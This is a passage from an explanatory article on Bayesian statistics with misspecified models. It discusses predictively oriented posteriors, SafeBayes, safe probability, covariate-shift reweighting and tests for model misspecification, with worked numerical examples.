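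Their other test modelled a contaminant carried by groundwater, using equations that left out part of the way it disperses. The standard posterior was narrow and centred on wrong values for the water's velocity and the rate of diffusion. The prediction-oriented posterior, which scored the 64 measurements separately, covered the data and gave less biased estimates. But the prior median for the velocity was exactly the true value, so a posterior that stays closer to the prior has an advantage in this comparison.

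White and colleagues then added a flexible term to the equations to represent the missing dispersion. The prediction-oriented forecast became narrower and still covered the data. The estimate of the diffusion rate improved, but that of the velocity got worse. Mixing over parameters and improving the model can therefore work together to improve prediction, though a better forecast does not guarantee a better estimate of every parameter.

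### The conflict with SafeBayes

SafeBayes is built to avoid hypercompression, whereas the PrO posterior seeks out mixtures that beat every member of the family.

The earlier regression with half the points at zero shows how both positions can make sense. We can add another mixture to the round-number version. Its members all have variance 0.0025, and their lines scatter around the true one just enough to give the forecast the correct variance of 0.05 away from zero.

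| | Log loss of the forecast | Squared error of its centre | Log loss of one member drawn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | −0.43 | 0.025 | −0.43 |
| Standard posterior average | −0.50 | 0.050 | 10.2 |
| Mixture centred on the true line | −1.08 | 0.025 | 7.7 |

The mixture in the last row has by far the lowest log loss, and its centre is as accurate as the best member's. The standard average's large squared error therefore came from its wrong centre, not from beating every member. But a single member drawn from the better mixture would still predict terribly, so it would not give an analyst a usable value of θ. The PrO experiments of 2025 do not include this regression, so they do not show how much data the method would need to find such a mixture.

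A mixture that matches the true distribution also has the right mean and leads to the right decisions, but this is not guaranteed for a mixture that is only closer to the truth than its members are. In the earlier example with three classifiers, no mixture has a lower log loss than the equally weighted one, yet it picks the wrong class more often than any single classifier does. The mixture is therefore the better choice for someone who needs probabilities, for example to set odds, while a single classifier is better for someone who has to name the class.

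### A distribution that no longer shrinks

McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight that a PrO posterior gives to a parameter value as roughly the share of the data that this value describes best. The uncertainty that remains in large samples then comes from the model's faults, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. They argue that this is closer to how scientists think about a model they know is imperfect. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses PrO posteriors to detect when a model is wrong.

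This spread does not measure uncertainty about the best value of θ. In the normal example with variance 4, 10,000 observations give the mean of the data to within about 0.04. The PrO posterior for θ still has a standard deviation of 1.73, and its central 95% interval runs from about −3.4 to 3.4. Reading that range as an interval for the mean would greatly overstate the uncertainty about the mean.

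Lai and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which each observation has its own θ and q describes how θ varies across the population. This can be literally true, as in their analysis of microscope images of a molecule whose bond angle differs between copies. The standard posterior concentrated on a single angle, while their method recovered the distribution of angles.

But a good forecast does not show that such variation exists. Data from a normal distribution with variance 4 look the same whether θ varies with variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, or θ is fixed and the noise has variance 4. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that if the noise level can vary as well as the mean, the data may not determine how to divide the spread between them, and they rely on the penalty to settle the division.

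The same caution applies to McLatchie and colleagues' analysis of 5,988 putts by professional golfers, which used logistic regression to predict success from distance. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest there may be two groups of golfers. However, the model uses only each putt's distance and outcome. Two groups with different curves would produce the same data as one group whose curve is their average, so the peaks may only compensate for a logistic curve with the wrong shape.

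The interpretation also affects joint forecasts of several outcomes. A standard predictive distribution draws one θ and uses it for all future observations. The PrO objective scores observations one at a time, so a forecast should draw a new θ for each. In the normal example, this gives the average of 100 new observations the correct standard deviation of 0.2. A single shared θ would give about 1.7, even though the forecast for each separate observation would be exactly right.

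## Which predictions from a wrong model can be trusted

A wrong model can forecast each new observation correctly but not the average of 100 of them, so whether its forecasts can be trusted depends on the task as well as the model. It also depends on the population of cases to which the analyst applies them.

*Safe probability* (Grünwald, 2017) gives the example of topic models, which treat the words of a text as independent draws. These models work well for finding out what a text is about, but nobody would use one to predict the next word. Bayes' rule gives an answer to both questions, and nothing in the calculation shows which one is reliable.

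### What the best normal linear model gets right

In some families, the member with the lowest log loss is also the best for other tasks. Grünwald and van Ommen show this for linear regression with normal errors. Let S(β) be the average squared error from predicting y with the weighted sum xβ. Averaging minus the logarithm of the normal density over the true distribution gives

expected log loss = S(β)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

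For any fixed σ², the log loss falls when S(β) falls, so the coefficients with the lowest log loss also have the lowest squared error. For any fixed β, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = S(β). The best member's variance therefore equals the average squared error of its own predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a member reliable because it correctly predicts its own accuracy.

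Neither result requires the family to contain the truth. Suppose y = x² exactly and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, and the best variance is 1/180. This variance equals the line's average squared error, even though the data contain no random error. If the analyst fixes σ² in advance, the best coefficients stay the same, but the best member is generally no longer reliable.

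These results hold for single members of the family. They also hold for the averaged forecast once the posterior has concentrated around the best member, but they can fail under hypercompression, when the averaged forecast is far from every member.

They also don't extend to absolute error. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the analyst fits a normal distribution. The best member has mean 1 and variance 1, and it correctly predicts an average squared error of 1. But it predicts an average absolute error of 0.80, while the actual figure is 0.74. Forecasting the true median instead of the mean would lower the actual figure to 0.69. The best member also gives a 16% probability to negative waiting times. An analyst who cares about absolute error can build a generalised posterior from that loss, but Grünwald and van Ommen find that replacing the log loss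 solves the problem only in some cases.

They also do not extend to the error at a particular x. In the regression with half the points at zero, the best member's variance of 0.025 is correct only as an average of 0 at the easy points and 0.05 at the others. Its nominal 95% prediction intervals contain every outcome at the easy points but only 83% of the others. Overall coverage is 92% rather than 95%, because getting the average squared error right does not guarantee the right coverage.

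### Safe probability

Grünwald turns statements like these into definitions. The analyst starts with a set of distributions that might be true, then chooses one convenient distribution, which may be false, to predict an outcome U from information V. The convenient distribution is safe for a task if, whichever distribution in the set is true, its predictions are as good on average as they would be if the convenient one were true. The table describes four of the main versions of safety in plain words.

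| Name | What must hold under every distribution in the set |
|---|---|
| Valid | The forecast is the true distribution of U given V |
| Squared-error optimal | The forecast's mean is the true mean of U given V |
| Calibrated | Among all cases with the same forecast, U follows that forecast |
| Unbiased | The forecasts' means average out to the true mean of U |

Validity implies the other three conditions in the table. If a regression family contains the true mean of y at every x but has the wrong error distribution, the member with the true mean is squared-error optimal but not valid. The line x − 1/6 satisfies only the weakest condition. Its predictions average 1/3, as y does, but at x = 0 it predicts −1/6. It has the lowest squared error of any line, but to be squared-error optimal in Grünwald's sense, it would need the lowest of any function.

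In one of Grünwald's examples, the same forecast is safe for one bet and unsafe for another. An analyst knows that U equals 1 in 90% of cases, but not how U is related to V, which is 0 or 1. Given V, the probability that U = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so an analyst who allows for every possibility seems to know less after seeing V than before. Grünwald's alternative is to ignore V and forecast 0.9. Someone who bets on U = 1 at the same stakes in every case will then win as often as expected. But suppose that U always equals V, and that a bookmaker offers the bet only when V = 0. The bet then always loses, because U is 0 whenever it is offered, even though the forecast is still 0.9.

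Safety is also only a minimum requirement. Grünwald points out that a forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance every day would be roughly calibrated in the Netherlands, but not very useful.

The width corrections described earlier are designed to give correct coverage, but correct coverage does not make every other use of the posterior safe. Suppose ten observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the analyst uses the correct model with a flat prior. The 95% intervals contain θ in 95% of data sets, whatever θ is. The analyst can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $2 if θ is positive, and does so whenever the posterior probability that θ is positive is above one half. If θ is really −0.1, the analyst buys the ticket in 38% of data sets, expecting a profit, and loses $1 each time.

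Safety always depends on which distributions the analyst considers possible. For example, to call a regression safe for the mean of y, the analyst must assume that the family contains the true mean function. The analyst still has to make assumptions, but only those the task requires.

In the preprint of *Safe Probability* (2016), Grünwald imagines every statistical analysis coming with a safety statement that lists the inferences its conclusions support. For example, the statement would specify whether a regression works only for inputs like those in the data or also for others. Grünwald concedes that the theory is still too complicated for this to become normal practice.

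### When the inputs change

For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line for y = x² is 3x − 13/6, and its average squared error is again 1/180. Suppose an analyst instead uses the line x − 1/6, which was fitted to inputs between 0 and 1. The two lines differ by 2x − 2, which has a mean square of 4/3 between 1 and 2. The best line's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with x, so the average squared error of the analyst's line is 4/3 + 1/180 = 241/180, or about 1.34. This is 241 times its error on the original range. At x = 2, it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4. The fitted variance is still 1/180, so the model's predictive uncertainty is also unreliable on the new range.

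Statisticians call such a change covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of x changes while the distribution of y given x stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that this shift does not change the target if the conditional family is correct, because the true member is then best for every distribution of x.

Even a correct model predicts less accurately outside the range of its data. Suppose the analyst adds a term in x² to the line, and each observation has a random error with variance v. With n inputs between 0 and 1, the fitted curve's average squared error is about 3v/n on that range and about 255v/n between 1 and 2. More data reduce the curve's error but cannot reduce the straight line's error of 1.34.

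The relation between x and y can change too. In the example with the copied input, the conditional fit correctly gives y = 1 a probability of 0.8 when both inputs are 1. Suppose the copying stops, and the second input becomes an independent reading with accuracy 0.8. The correct probability is now 0.94, so the conditional fit is wrong. The joint fit already gave 0.94, and it is exactly right for the new population even though it was wrong for the original one.

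### Reweighting the data

If an analyst knows which inputs to expect, one remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to observations that resemble the new cases. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that if the model is wrong, the best weight in large samples is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_old is the density of the inputs in the data and p_new is their density among the new cases. The analyst then maximises the sum of w(xᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). Using the same weights as exponents on the likelihood would give a posterior in which each observation has its own learning rate.

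Reweighting requires the data to include some inputs from every region where new cases can fall. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, it cannot help with predictions between 1 and 2. Reweighting also makes the estimates more variable, because a few observations can get most of the weight.

To limit this, Shimodaira also proposed raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. Suppose again that y = x², with 90% of the inputs in the data between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, and that these shares are reversed among new cases. The correct weights are 1/9 for the lower inputs and 9 for the higher ones. The table shows the line that each λ gives in large samples. The last column is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, a common measure of how many equally weighted observations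 the sample is worth.

| Power λ | Line | Average squared error on new cases | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1.62x − 0.44 | 0.260 | 100% |
| ½ | 2x − 0.67 | 0.089 | 36% |
| 1 (full weights) | 2.38x − 1.21 | 0.063 | 12% |

Full weights give the best line, but they reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 120. Using the square roots of the weights gives most of the improvement with about three times the effective sample size, so it may predict better than full weights when data are limited.

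Full weights usually shrink the effective sample size more as the number of inputs grows, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns. Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. The effective sample size is then 78% of the actual size with one input, but less than 1% with 20. The analyst usually has to estimate the two densities too, which adds error.

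Reweighting only finds the member with the lowest average loss across the new inputs. The third line in the table still has more than ten times the average squared error of the line that best fits the range between 1 and 2 alone, because the third line must also fit the 10% of new cases below 1.

### Scoring forecasts on new data

The most direct check is to score the model on outcomes it has not yet seen, either held-out data or, as in SafeBayes, each outcome in turn. The average log loss then shows which of several models predicts best for cases like those in the data.

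But forecasts with a good log loss can still perform badly on another task, as in the regression with half the points at zero. An analyst who cares about squared error should therefore score them by squared error.

Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that SafeBayes can also serve, loosely speaking, as a check on the model. Under some conditions, Bayesians who believe their model expect the posterior to concentrate quickly. Parameters drawn from the posterior should then soon predict almost as well as the forecast averaged over the posterior. If they keep predicting much worse, something is wrong with the likelihood or the prior.

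Held-out data from the old population also cannot reveal errors on new inputs. For the line x − 1/6, any number of held-out points between 0 and 1 would just confirm the error of 1/180. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that cross-validation can be biased when the inputs change. Weighting the held-out losses by w(x) can correct this bias, but the weighted scores can be unstable for the same reason that weighted estimates can.

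Gelman and Shalizi favour checking a model by comparing the real data with simulated data sets. This check needs no held-out data, but it uses the same data to fit and test the model, so it tends to miss faults.

Jewson describes another approach, sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the model slightly and sees whether the conclusions change. Parameters often mean different things in different models, so it can be easier to compare predictions. A large change is a warning, but a small one may only mean that the models share the same fault. For example, replacing normal errors with Laplace errors changes the best line for y = x² between 0 and 1 from x − 1/6 to x − 3/16. The two lines differ by only 1/48, but at x = 2 both predict about 1.8, while the true value is 4.

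### Calibration within regions of x

An overall average can hide errors that cancel out, so it helps to check the held-out cases separately in different regions of x. In each region, the analyst can compare the model's implied squared error with the actual squared error, or count how often prediction intervals contain the outcome. In the regression with half the points at zero, this would show that the model's error estimate is too high at zero and too low elsewhere.

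The check can only find differences between the regions that the analyst chose. In the betting example, where U always equals V, the forecast of 0.9 looks perfectly calibrated until the analyst separates the cases by V and finds actual frequencies of 0 and 1.

Smaller regions give more detail but contain fewer cases. If a region has 50 cases, the observed coverage of a correct 95% interval has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Splitting each of ten inputs in two creates 1,024 regions, so 10,000 cases would average about ten per region. The check also tests one outcome at a time, so it can miss errors in joint forecasts of several outcomes.

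### Comparing joint and discriminative fits

If a joint family is correct and the inputs and outcomes are informative enough to determine θ, its joint and conditional fits approach the same estimate. A difference too large to be due to chance is therefore evidence against the joint family.

In the copied-input example, both estimates depend on the same count of correct inputs, so they rise and fall together across data sets. With 100 observations, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.012, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.67 leaves little doubt that the joint family is wrong.

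We can't tell from the comparison whether the conditional predictions are right. They are right in this example, but the two fits could also differ when both are wrong. Agreement between the fits is even less informative, because they always agree when the inputs and outcomes have separate parameters with independent priors, however badly a straight line describes y = x².

### Comparing standard and predictively oriented posteriors

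*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Qingyang Liu and colleagues, first posted December 2025) proposes another check, which compares the standard posterior with the predictively oriented posterior. The analyst fits the predictively oriented one by scoring the mixture of the members' forecasts. In large samples, the two posteriors' forecasts should nearly agree if the model is correct, but not if a mixture of members can predict better than any single member.

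The test compares forecasts instead of parameters, because the two posteriors for θ narrow at different rates. It works as follows:

1. Compute both posteriors and measure the average squared distance between their forecasts at the observed inputs, using the maximum mean discrepancy.
2. Simulate many new data sets from the fitted model at the same inputs.
3. Repeat the first step for each simulated data set.
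4. Reject the model if the distance for the real data is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

Liu and colleagues tried this on three simple regression problems. When the model was wrong, the distance was far above the simulated values. Faults were easier to detect with more data and harder with more parameters. Changing the weight on the prior by a factor of ten had little effect.

The proof that the test has the right false-alarm rate in large samples applies only to models that are linear in the parameters, and it excludes normal priors. It also assumes that the distance between the forecasts shrinks slowly enough when the model is correct, which nobody has yet established in general.

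Liu and colleagues' main application is seismic tomography, which infers how fast waves travel through different parts of the ground from their arrival times at sensors. In a simulated example, 16 sensors took turns sending out a wave, which gave 256 travel times for estimating the speed in each of 441 grid cells. Repeating the estimation for many simulated data sets, as the test requires, would have taken too long, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. This comparison took only about twice as much computation as the standard posterior alone.

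The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions, but clearly differed in both estimated speeds and uncertainty when it had the wrong ones. The standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors but more uncertain than the other posterior in the central region. The comparison can therefore reveal a realistic fault, but a single simulated case, judged by eye, is not enough to estimate how often the method would miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

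The comparison also can't detect faults that mixing doesn't help correct. For example, suppose the normal model fixes the variance at 1 but the data have variance 1/4. With 100 observations, the standard forecast has a variance of 1.010 and the predictively oriented forecast has a variance of 1.013. If the model were correct, the predictively oriented forecast would have a variance of about 1.11, so the two forecasts would be further apart. The test would therefore not reject this model, even though its variance is four times the true variance. Checking the coverage of the model's prediction intervals on held-out data would reveal the fault.
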